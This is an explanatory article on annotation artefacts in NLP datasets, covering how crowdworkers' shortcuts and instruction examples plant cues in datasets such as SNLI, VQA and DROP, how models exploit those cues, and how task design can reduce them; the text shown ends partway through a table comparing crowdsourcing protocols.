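# Annotation artefacts: how annotators' preference for obvious patterns shapes datasets, and how models exploit it

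## What annotation artefacts are and how they inflate a score

Annotation artefacts are unintended patterns in a dataset that come from the habits of the people who wrote or labelled it. Developers of language models train a model on most of the examples in such a dataset and test it on the rest. A model that learns an artefact present in both parts scores higher on the test. The artefact may not help on other data, in which case the score overstates how well the model can do the task.

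Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open a second (the hypothesis). Two large NLI datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), recur throughout the literature. Both use hypotheses written by crowdworkers, who are paid per item to write or label examples, usually through an online platform.

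### The writing task behind SNLI

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) set out to build an NLI dataset large enough to train neural networks. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, contributed to its 570,152 sentence pairs.

Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo (the entailed hypothesis), one that might be true (the neutral hypothesis), and one that was definitely false (the contradicting hypothesis). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a definitely true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false.

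Asking for all three kinds of sentence every time kept the labels balanced. Tying both sentences to one scene largely settled whether they referred to the same event, which had been a problem in earlier datasets. Letting workers write freely also produced richer sentences than editing an existing string had. But workers knew the label before they wrote each sentence, so any habits they had for writing false captions ended up mostly in the contradictions, and any habits for writing merely possible ones mostly in the neutral pairs.

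*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect with a caption from SNLI: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | What the worker did |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Dropped the gender and loosened the number |
| Neutral | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Added a purpose |
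| Contradiction | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Inserted "not" |

All three sentences are correct answers to the instructions. But when many workers make the same choices, a purpose clause becomes a sign of a neutral pair, and the word "not" a sign of a contradiction, whatever the caption was. From here on, "annotation artefact" means a pattern that people leave in a dataset by the way they produce it, and that predicts the answer without the reasoning the task calls for.

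*Data Excellence for AI* (2021) cites a different definition by Han and colleagues, under which artefacts arise when annotations capture workers' idiosyncrasies that are irrelevant to the task. This definition fits a single worker's pet phrases, but it fits the loading-dock sentences less well because many workers make the same moves in them.

### Cues that give the answer away, and cases that hardly occur

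Artefacts go with two kinds of harm, and a dataset can suffer from either without the other.

A cue predicts a label when it occurs with that label much more often than with the others. A model trained on such data can learn a shortcut, a rule that works on the dataset but not on the task in general. For example, the rule "if the hypothesis contains 'not', answer contradiction" does better than chance on SNLI but mislabels any entailed hypothesis that contains "not".

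The other harm is poor coverage. When workers keep to the few constructions that come to mind, the dataset contains few or no examples of others. A model then has little data to learn those constructions from, and the test has few items that could reveal a failure.

In *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, Bowman (2016) tagged 100 random SNLI test pairs by hand and found two patterns that mostly went with one label. Nine hypotheses added a restricting phrase or modifier to the premise, and eight of these were neutral. Three had the form "There is X" or "There are X", and all three were entailed. He also noted that SNLI lacks phenomena such as tense, the order of events, opinions and beliefs, because its sentences describe single scenes. He cautioned that 100 pairs give only a rough idea of frequencies.

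*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that SNLI pairs with a negation are contradictions 58.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Only 3.3% of contradictions contain a negation. The word "not" is therefore a useful cue, but the dataset has very little from which a model could learn how negation changes the meaning of a sentence.

In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found a negation in 1.19% of SNLI sentences, while the share in general English ranged from 8.69% in Wikipedia to 29.92% in written conversations. They attributed the low figure to SNLI's source captions, which describe pictures in affirmative statements. The choice of source text can therefore leave a dataset short of negation before annotators write anything.

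### What thin coverage does to a score

The following invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. A model is right on 95% of common cases and 10% of rare ones. Rare cases make up 1% of the benchmark (the test set developers use to compare models) and 20% of the cases in real use.

- Benchmark: 0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 10% = 94.15%
- Real use: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%

The model is the same in both lines, and only the mix of cases differs. The 16.15-point gap is the difference in the share of rare cases (0.19) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between common and rare cases (85 points). The gap does not depend on any cue that gives the answer away.

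The same arithmetic explains why developers may not notice an improvement either. If they raised accuracy on the rare cases from 10% to 95%, the accuracy users experience would rise by 17 points, but the benchmark score would rise by only 0.85 points, or eight or nine more correct answers on a test of a thousand items.

In practice, the two shares are seldom known. *BenchBrowser* (2026) points out that many benchmarks, including WinoGrande and BIG-bench, lack detailed capability annotations, so it is hard to tell which skill a given item tests. Anyone who wants to know the share of a rare case therefore has to determine it separately.

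For negation there is a real parallel to the invented figures. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, studied eight datasets and called a negation important if removing it changes the correct answer. They then trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each dataset and scored it separately on the different kinds of item. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a text answers a question, the model reached 0.93 on items without negation and 0.91 on items with it. (The measure is macro F1, which averages performance over the possible answers and has a maximum of 1.)

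That difference looks harmless because 97.7% of the negations in QNLI were unimportant. Where the negation did matter, the model scored 0.67, though this figure is rough because only about 20 of the 852 items with a negation fall into that group. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, gives a more reliable comparison, since about 100 of its 184 items with a negation depend on the negation. The model scored 0.47 on those and 0.62 on the others.

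Missing examples may not be the whole explanation. *ScoNe* (2023) reviews experiments in which BERT, the model from which RoBERTa derives, failed on datasets that test negation after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, but succeeded once it had also trained on examples of that kind. This suggests a gap in the data. But when Hossain and colleagues added negations to MultiNLI pairs by hand in a 2020 study, the models still struggled after training on the new pairs. Negations already occur in 22.63% of MultiNLI's sentences, although about half of those in the study's sample made no difference to the answer. Negation itself is probably part of the difficulty, in which case more examples would help only partly.

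### Why the test set gives no warning

Developers usually collect all the examples and then split them into training and test sets. The test items are new to the model, but the same people wrote them under the same instructions, so they contain the same cues in similar proportions and have the same gaps. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from SNLI, where the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailed pairs in either the training or the test set. A model that rules out entailment whenever the word "cat" appears therefore loses almost no accuracy on the test.

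In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the shapes' positions rather than their appearance. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated the stars from the moons in the original pictures, so more pictures of the same kind cannot reveal which of the three a network uses.

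If a contradiction contains "not", a model can label it correctly either by comparing the two sentences or by detecting that one word.

Bowman and colleagues placed each original SNLI caption in only one of the training, development and test sets, so that no model is tested on a caption from its training data. This rule does not separate the workers, however, so sentences by the same worker can appear in both the training and test sets.

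Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested how accurate a model is on examples by workers who wrote none of its training data. OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, has 5,457 examples by 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24% of them. The researchers held back everything written by five of the less productive workers, trained BERT on the rest, and compared its accuracy on the held-back examples with that from a random split of the same size. Across five such groups, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than with the random split. On MultiNLI, which has 380 workers, the five results ranged from a loss of 4.6 points to a gain of 2.5.

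Personal habits therefore seem to matter most where a few people write most of a small dataset. MultiNLI could still contain artefacts despite its result, because habits that all workers share, or take from the same instructions, remain on both sides of the split even when the workers differ.

### Label errors, disagreement and contamination

Someone checking the data one example at a time would have no reason to object to any of the loading-dock sentences. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artefacts do not make any particular example incorrect; the problem is in the distribution, which leans towards certain kinds of entailed, neutral and contradicting sentence. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that artefacts are visible only across the whole dataset, so people cannot catch them by inspecting single examples. Artefacts differ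 in this way from three other faults that also distort scores.

**Label errors** are wrong recorded answers, which more opinions can correct. Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to label each pair in about 10% of SNLI, and adopted any label that at least three of the five people, including the writer, had chosen. The majority overruled the writer in 6.8% of these pairs. Such a check does not remove artefacts. A contradiction that a worker made by inserting "not" passes because its label is correct.

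Reasonable people can read the same pair differently, and then no single answer is simply right. For example, SNLI pairs the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" with the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three people labelled the pair neutral, one entailment and one contradiction. All five labels matched for 58.3% of the validated pairs, and 2.0% had no majority label. Some of the 6.8% above may reflect different readings rather than mistakes. High agreement is not evidence against artefacts, because people easily agree on the label for a blunt negation.

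**Contamination** is the presence of test items in a model's training data, which allows the model to reproduce answers it has already seen. Researchers can distinguish it from artefacts by testing the model on new items written by the same workers under the same instructions. A score inflated by contamination should fall on these items, whereas a score inflated by artefacts should fall only when the way of writing changes.

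Relabelling, measuring agreement and searching for copied items will therefore not find a cue that reveals the answer. Researchers can find such cues with a partial-input baseline, which is a model trained and tested without an essential part of the input, such as the premise, question or image. If the model scores well above chance, the remaining input contains cues to the answer. In SNLI, for example, a classifier can label about two thirds of the hypotheses correctly without the premise.

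## Why annotators write the obvious case

A crowdworker paid per item earns twice as much per hour by writing an acceptable example in one minute instead of two. When examples are checked one at a time, workers also get no credit for variety. It therefore usually makes sense for them to submit the first acceptable sentence they think of, and many workers think of similar sentences.

Annotators write the obvious case partly to save effort. They also have habits that they keep even when they work hard, and some tasks steer all of them towards the same wording.

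### Satisficing, availability and representativeness

Cognitive heuristics are mental shortcuts that let people decide quickly and with little effort. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) looked for signs of three of these heuristics in people who write reading comprehension questions.

Satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in 1956, means settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. Survey respondents who satisfice may give the same answer to several questions in a row or agree with every statement. Someone who satisfices in a writing task may skim the passage and submit a short question without revising it.

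Availability is the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether more English words begin with K or have K as their third letter. More than 70% wrongly chose the first, because words that begin with K are easier to recall. An annotator who has just thought of a multiple-choice question already has the correct answer in mind, and may enter it as the first option before inventing the wrong ones. People also remember the beginning and end of a series better than the middle, so annotators may draw questions from the first or last sentence of the passage.

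Representativeness is the tendency to decide by similarity, as when someone picks a film because it resembles others they liked. A question writer who relies on it may reuse a form that worked before, such as "which of the following is true?", or copy words from the passage. The link between heuristic and behaviour is less clear here, because reusing a form also saves time. Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge that one behaviour can reflect several heuristics.

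### How Malaviya and colleagues measured the shortcuts

The researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to read the opening of a Wikipedia article, 50 to 250 words long, and write a challenging question with four answer options. The instructions ruled out questions answerable from the question alone or the passage alone. Only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of 98% could take part, and the pay was about $15 an hour. The 73 workers wrote 1,225 questions while the interface recorded their keystrokes and working time.

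| Heuristic | What the worker does | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Spends little time | Working time, also relative to the length of the passage |
| Satisficing | Makes little effort | Length of the question and options, and number of words typed |
| Availability | Writes the correct option first | Whether the first option is the correct one |
| Availability | Uses the start or end of the passage | Whether the answer matches words in the first or last sentence |
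| Representativeness | Reuses one question form | Average word overlap between the worker's questions |
| Representativeness | Copies from the passage | Longest sequence of words, with gaps allowed, that the passage shares with the question or options |

A single question is weak evidence of a worker's habits, because a worker who positioned the correct option at random would still put it first a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore averaged each measurement over all of a worker's questions. They also combined the measurements into one score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most between workers.

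None of this shows what a worker was thinking, and a worker can think for a long time before writing a short question. As a check, the researchers gave the workers versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp. Many people say the lamp costs $50, but it costs $25. One version had seven numerical items, and another had nine verbal items because the numerical ones partly test mathematical ability.

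Of the 59 workers who had written at least five questions, 49 completed the tests. The measurements correlated moderately with the test results, and the combined score correlated most strongly. For each behaviour, the researchers then kept whichever version of the measurement agreed best with the tests. Some of that agreement may be luck, because there were only 49 people and several versions to choose from.

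The behaviours tend to occur in the same people. 68% of workers were in the top quarter on at least one of the six measurements, and 14% were in the top quarter on at least four. If the measurements were unrelated, those figures would be about 82% and 4%.

### Easier questions and weaker training data

Malaviya and colleagues next tested whether models that cannot do the task properly score higher on questions written by heuristic-prone workers. One model used only the word overlap between each option and the passage and question. It answered 42.3% of all the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Partial-input baselines scored 42.4% without the passage, 59.5% without the question, and 56.0% with only the first and last sentences of the passage. One of the researchers also answered the questions after seeing each passage for 30 seconds, and got 79.8% right.

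The 59.5% is striking because workers had been told to avoid questions that the passage alone gives away, and this was evidently not enough to keep cues out.

These models generally solved a larger share of the questions written by the most heuristic-prone workers. The measures of availability and representativeness and the combined score were good indicators of easy questions, while time and effort were only weakly related to how many questions the models solved. The pattern also held for 1,982 questions from another study, on passages from many sources, except for the measure based on first and last sentences. When the researchers read the questions, they found that those by heuristic-prone workers were less often valid and more often answerable by matching words in the passage.

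In the last experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions written by the third of workers who scored highest on a measure, and tested it on the remaining questions. For comparison, they trained a model on the same number of questions written by randomly chosen workers and again tested it on the rest.

| Measurement used to select workers | Accuracy, highest-scoring third (%) | Accuracy, random workers (%) | Difference (points) |
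|---|---|---|---|
| Little time | 84.27 | 87.42 | −3.15 |
| Little effort | 85.06 | 88.56 | −3.50 |
| Correct option first | 87.33 | 87.92 | −0.59 |
| Start or end of passage | 84.78 | 88.07 | −3.29 |
| Reused question form | 86.86 | 86.64 | +0.22 |
| Copying | 83.75 | 86.94 | −3.19 |
| Combined score | 83.40 | 86.94 | −3.54 |

Training on data from the workers with the highest combined scores gave 83.4% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for randomly chosen workers. Four of the six measurements, used separately, gave a similar loss, but writing the correct option first and reusing a question form did not.

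However, the two models were tested on different questions, which weakens the comparison. The model trained on questions from heuristic-prone workers was tested on questions from less heuristic-prone ones, which the earlier results suggest are harder. Part of the 3.5-point loss may therefore come from a harder test rather than from worse training data. The training sets were also small, with 332 to 415 questions each.

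These results come from one task and 73 people. They are also correlations, so they cannot establish that the shortcuts made the questions easier. Workers less skilled at writing questions might both copy more from the passage and write easier questions.

### When people save effort

Malaviya and colleagues examined three conditions that might push workers towards shortcuts: the length of the passage, the number of names in it, and the number of questions the worker had already written. None correlated significantly with the measurements, and the largest correlation was 0.16.

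The fatigue result deserves caution because Malaviya's workers may have stopped before fatigue could show. The researchers asked them to do no more than eight batches of four questions, which is two hours of work at the estimated 15 minutes per batch. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators who looked for arguments with unstated parts in tweets consistently reported that their capacity and the quality of their work dropped after two hours in a day. These were self-reports from five people doing a demanding labelling task.

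Extra work changed what annotators did in one experiment, although they were judging rather than writing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. A randomly chosen half had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This half rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, as satisficing would predict. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others).

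Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, and found no meaningful improvement. They suggest that participants may have thought the £0.75 bonus too small or too hard to win, or may already have been doing their best.

Working time seems to be a poor measure of care. In the same experiment, annotators' total working time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, although slower annotators did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age and attitudes to AI. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three annotators whose typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. They also gave the same label to more tweets in a row, yet they spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on. Practice also makes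 people faster, so a dataset builder who excludes the quickest workers may lose good ones and keep the artefacts.

Carelessness is a separate and more visible problem. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, the researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. A quality check can catch careless workers by their wrong answers, but it does not remove artefacts.

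### Whether models learn the annotator

Careful workers still have favourite topics and turns of phrase, and a few people often write much of a dataset. According to Geva and colleagues' figures, the five most productive workers wrote about 22% of MultiNLI, 53% of OpenBookQA and 70% of CommonsenseQA. Uneven contributions remain common in labelling work too. The 170 annotators of *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a dataset of Icelandic blog comments, made an average of 113.7 annotations each, but the median was 27.5.

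In the first of three other experiments on these datasets, Geva and colleagues added to every example the ID of the worker who wrote it, then retrained BERT. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The ID contains nothing about the question, so the gains mean that knowing who wrote an example helps to predict its answer.

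Models do not normally receive such identifiers, so the researchers trained BERT to recognise the five most productive workers from the text alone. Its F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false identifications, were between 0.76 and 0.91 for the CommonsenseQA workers and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA worker, but below 0.5 on MultiNLI.

A model may do badly on a new worker's examples because it was not trained on that worker's habits, or because the examples are hard. The third experiment tested which explanation was right. The researchers moved 10% to 30% of one worker's examples into the training set and removed others to keep its size constant. If the examples were inherently hard, this should have helped little. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for all five workers. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly changed,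 so the differences between workers there are probably due to some workers' examples being harder.

The results for groups of unseen workers are less clear on CommonsenseQA than on OpenBookQA. They ranged from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5, and varied too much between runs to support many conclusions. On Malaviya's questions, testing on unseen workers had hardly any effect in itself. Training on randomly chosen workers and testing on the others gave 86.9%, compared with 87.5% for a split that ignored who wrote each question. Workers in that study were supposed to write no more than 32 questions each, which may have kept individual habits from dominating.

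### Workers who use language models

Workers can now save more effort than these heuristics allow by having a language model write the text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed responses written with a language model. Earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that roughly a third of workers use one for such tasks.

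The survey does not measure how common the practice is, because researchers who see it as a problem were more likely to answer, and others may have missed it in their data. The signs researchers relied on are also uncertain. Of the 44, 28 mentioned unusually fast completion, which can have other causes, and 14 mentioned high similarity between different workers' responses.

Velutharambath and colleagues cite several studies in which text written with language models had a less varied vocabulary and differed less from one author to the next. If many workers use the same assistant, they come to share its habits, and testing on examples from held-out workers will probably not expose the resulting artefacts.

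### Tasks that steer the writer

Some tasks produce patterns in the text no matter who writes it. Workers may copy patterns from the examples in their instructions, but the kind of answer they have to write can be enough to create patterns on its own.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) studied a dataset meant to test common sense. Workers read the first four sentences of a story and wrote two final sentences, one fitting and one unfitting. A model then had to pick the fitting one. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work. The fitting ending was "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance," and the unfitting one was "John was happy about being rejected."

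The dataset's creators had the same person write both endings so that differences in style between people could not reveal the answer, and nine simple models had scored close to chance. Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the length of the endings and short sequences of words and characters, without giving it the story. It still classified single endings as fitting or unfitting correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When choosing between the two endings of a story, it reached 72.4%, only 2.3 points below the best system of the time.

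No single difference was large. Fitting endings averaged 8.75 words and unfitting ones 8.47. Unfitting endings began with a name more often, used "and" less often, and contained fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". Some of these differences also appear between truthful and deceptive writing. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that deliberately writing something wrong puts people in a different state of mind. This explanation would fit SNLI, where workers also had to write sentences they knew to be false.

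A third kind of ending, written by the same person as the rest of the story, supports the idea that the task matters. These original endings averaged 11 words. The classifier was 68.5% accurate at telling them from the fitting endings that other workers added later, although both kinds make sense.

Annotators' examples also depend on what they can see while writing. In the first version of VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, workers looked at the picture while they wrote a question about it, and they tended to ask about things that were there. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) points out that people asked whether there was a clock tower only when the picture contained one. The answer to questions that began "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading further or looking at the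 picture was 87% accurate.

Other cues in VQA probably come more from the photographs than from the annotators. "Tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", perhaps only because the collection contained many tennis pictures. "2" was the correct answer to 39% of questions beginning "How many".

Together, such cues can help a model answer many questions correctly without the picture. A model given only the question scored 48.2%, while the best model that Goyal and colleagues tested scored 60.4% when given the picture as well. Always answering "yes" scored 27.4%.

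### When the obvious case is the right one

Shortcuts often work well. Malaviya and colleagues cite the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier, who argued in 2011 that heuristics can lead to accurate judgements under uncertainty. A worker who finds a question form that produces clear questions has good reason to keep using it, and there is no sign in the training results that reusing a form did harm.

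This is a better defence of the worker's choice than of the dataset, because questions that are good individually can still be too similar to each other. In Malaviya's data, individual questions from workers prone to using heuristics were also less often valid.

A second objection is that the world is skewed too, so a dataset without skew would misrepresent it. Goyal and colleagues encountered this skew when they asked workers to find, among 24 similar pictures, one that changed the answer to a question. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object in question was so small that the similar pictures didn't include it, but in other cases a picture that would change the answer was rare, such as one of a banana that is not yellow.

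In a position paper in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop*, Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro argue that removing such skew can mislead people. They imagine an image search for "nurse" in which 870 of the top 1,000 results show women. If the search engine evened out the numbers without telling users, someone who wanted to know the share of men in nursing would get the wrong impression. They would rather measure the skew, disclose it and let users decide whether to adjust for it.

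It helps dataset builders to ask whether a pattern would remain if the data were collected differently. Most bananas would still be yellow, so a model that learns this pattern has learned something about bananas. But "yes" would outnumber "no" by much less in answers to questions beginning "Do you see a" if the people asking could not see the picture, so that pattern mostly reflects how the questions were collected. Even when a pattern is real, as with bananas, a test with only yellow ones cannot show whether the model would notice a green one.

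## Designing the task so that annotators cover more cases

Dataset designers decide who takes part, what annotators read before they start, what feedback they get and how freely they write. Researchers have compared some of these choices in controlled trials. Several changes made answers harder to guess from part of the input, but when researchers also trained models on the new data, the models were not clearly better in any trial.

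### Examples in the instructions

Instructions usually describe the task briefly and then show a few examples. Workers can save effort by using an example as a template. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) use the term instruction bias for the over-representation of patterns that workers copy from the instructions. They looked for it in 14 English datasets, mostly for question answering.

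For each dataset, the researchers read the examples in the instructions and noted recurring sequences of two or more words. They merged similar sequences, such as "how long did" and "how long was", and took the most frequent as the dominant pattern. They then counted how often it appeared in the collected data. On average, the dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of a dataset's instruction examples and in about 60% of the items that workers wrote.

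Questions in DROP, a reading comprehension dataset, are supposed to require steps such as counting, adding or sorting. Seven of the ten examples in the instructions for workers were "How many" questions about field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns. Workers then wrote 77,409 training questions, and 62.5% of both the training and test questions had the same form. Sorting events by date is also numerical reasoning, but most of the examples gave workers no reason to think of it.

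In five datasets, the pattern was even more common in the data than in the instructions. Quoref, for example, is a dataset about what pronouns and descriptions refer to. Variants of "What is the name" made up 36% of the examples in its instructions and 57% of its training questions. The instructions for ClariQ, another of the five, had 18 examples, so a long list does not help if most of the examples have the same form.

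Some of these patterns are weak evidence of copying. The dominant pattern in CosmosQA is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is how many English questions begin. In MC-TACO, a dataset about time, 87.6% of the duration questions begin with "how long", which is an obvious way to ask about duration.

To find out how much the examples contribute, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for MC-TACO and Quoref, with and without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68% of the MC-TACO duration questions used "how long", compared with 38% without. For Quoref, 32% of the questions used "What is the name" with examples, compared with 8% without. Over half of the "how long" questions might have appeared anyway, but most of the "What is the name" questions seem to come from the examples. However, the group was small, and the students were not crowdworkers.

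SNLI's instructions may have had a similar effect. Gururangan and colleagues found "animal" and "outdoors" among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI, and both appear in the instructions' example of a definitely true caption, "There are animals outdoors". The instructions' sample captions also dropped the number of dogs and added a purpose, and workers did both. Gururangan and colleagues think these examples probably primed the workers, but they had no version of SNLI collected without them. Many of the photographs were also taken outdoors, which would explain some uses of "outdoors".

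### What copied patterns do to a model

Parmar and colleagues divided seven of the datasets into items with the dominant pattern and items without it. They trained models first on the pattern items alone and then on all items, and tested them on both kinds. For six datasets they used T5, a pretrained language model, in versions with 220 million and 770 million parameters. For the seventh, DROP, they used only NumNet+, a 355-million-parameter model built for numerical reasoning, and counted it with the smaller models. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

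| Models | Training data | Score on pattern items | Score on other items | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Pattern items only | 55.9 | 42.2 | 24.5% |
| Larger | Pattern items only | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8.3% |
| Smaller | All items | 56.4 | 52.4 | 7.1% |
| Larger | All items | 54.8 | 53.4 | 2.6% |

Only the smaller models' averages include DROP, so the two sizes are not directly comparable here. Excluding DROP, the smaller T5 scored about 16% lower on items without the pattern after training on pattern items, and about 10% lower after training on all items. The larger T5 still had a smaller gap. Size made less difference for BART, another pretrained model. After training on all items, its smaller version scored 10.5% lower on items without the pattern, and its larger version 10.4% lower.

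On DROP, the model trained only on pattern questions scored 75.7 on pattern questions and 31.8 on the rest. One likely reason is that the answer to a "How many" question is always a number, so the training data had no answers that were names or phrases. When trained on all the questions, the model scored 76.0 on pattern questions and 78.9 on the rest. Almost 29,000 of DROP's training questions lack the pattern, and this minority was evidently enough for the model to learn from.

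There were other exceptions in ROPES and MultiRC, where the larger T5, after training on all items, did better on the items without the pattern than on those with it (64.2 compared with 59.0 in ROPES, and 44.5 compared with 42.4 in MultiRC). The ROPES result is rough because only 42 of its test items have the pattern.

A model trained on all items may score lower on those without the pattern simply because they are harder. It is safer to compare scores on the same items after training on different data. On Quoref questions without the pattern, the smaller T5 scored 66.0 after training only on questions with the pattern and 73.1 after training on all questions, although part of that gain may come from having more data.

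Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each annotator a different random sample, but they did not test this. In *LINGO*, Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023) present a visual tool that lets designers compare instruction examples with collected items for shared words, length and vocabulary. They tested it on people revising instructions for language models, so its effect on crowdworkers is unknown.

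### Asking for variety and requiring it

Designers can also tell annotators which habits to avoid. For the inference task in *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean benchmarks, annotators were told to write sentences of similar length for every label, to avoid repeatedly inserting the same words, and to vary their strategies. All five labels assigned to a pair matched for 76% of the pairs, compared with 58% in SNLI. This suggests that the sentences were clear, but there was no comparison group to test whether the advice reduced artefacts.

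Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) compared four sets of instructions while building OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset of about 56,000 pairs. In the first, annotators followed the usual procedure and wrote one hypothesis per label. In the other three, they wrote three per label, because the researchers assumed they would use up the easiest idea first. The second set added nothing else. The third encouraged diversity and contradictions without negation, and promised a bonus for good work. The fourth allowed a negation in only one of the three contradictions and reduced pay for violations.

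Pairs from the changed procedures were harder for a RoBERTa model trained on a Chinese translation of MultiNLI. It was right on 78.9% of pairs from the usual procedure, 77.3% with three hypotheses, 71.3% with encouragement and 70.8% with the limit on negation. Third hypotheses were also somewhat harder than first ones.

Harder pairs still contained cues. Asking for three hypotheses without further guidance made labels easier to guess without the premise, mainly because annotators relied on negation to write contradictions. The problem remained when annotators were given encouragement, and 198 of the 212 hypotheses in that group containing the Chinese word for "any" were contradictions. When negation was limited, negation words were no longer among the strongest cues, but a word for "only" was, with 179 of its 216 uses in contradictions. A designer who restricts one habit therefore needs to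 check what annotators do instead.

### Recruitment and limits per worker

Choosing a small group of good writers makes quality easier to control but gives each writer's habits more influence on the dataset. According to Geva and colleagues, datasets often have only one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples.

That is a reason to limit how much each person writes. Hu and colleagues made sure that none of their 145 annotators wrote an excessive share, but they did not collect a version of the dataset without the limit, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

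Recruiting better-qualified writers does not replace good task design. Hu et al.'s annotators were university students of Chinese or other languages, but a hypothesis-only classifier, which never sees the premise, labelled about 66% of their pairs correctly. Hu et al. cite similar figures for datasets written by crowdworkers, with 62% for MultiNLI and 69% for SNLI.

### Training and feedback

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four procedures for writing multiple-choice questions about a passage. One group received only instructions, including examples of good and bad questions. A second group also had to explain in one to three sentences how to reach the answer and what made the question difficult.

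The other two groups completed a tutorial and three practice rounds. Graders judged whether their questions were clear, how closely someone would have to read the passage to answer them, how creative they were, and whether the wrong answers were tempting. Workers received feedback after each round, and the best 80% continued. Experts did all the grading in one group, while in the other they graded the first round and then the best crowdworkers took over.

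Each procedure produced about 1,500 questions. The table shows how far two models fell short of human accuracy on questions where all annotators agreed on the answer. It also shows how often a model trained without the question picked the right answer, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Procedure | RoBERTa's gap to humans (points) | UnifiedQA's gap to humans (points) | Accuracy without the question (%) | Cost per question |
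|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 7.0 | 2.9 | 69.9 | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 | 2.9 | 57.9 | $2.00 |
| Crowd feedback | 9.7 | 1.4 | 57.7 | $5.00 |
| Expert feedback | 13.9 | 6.7 | 52.0 | $3.76 |

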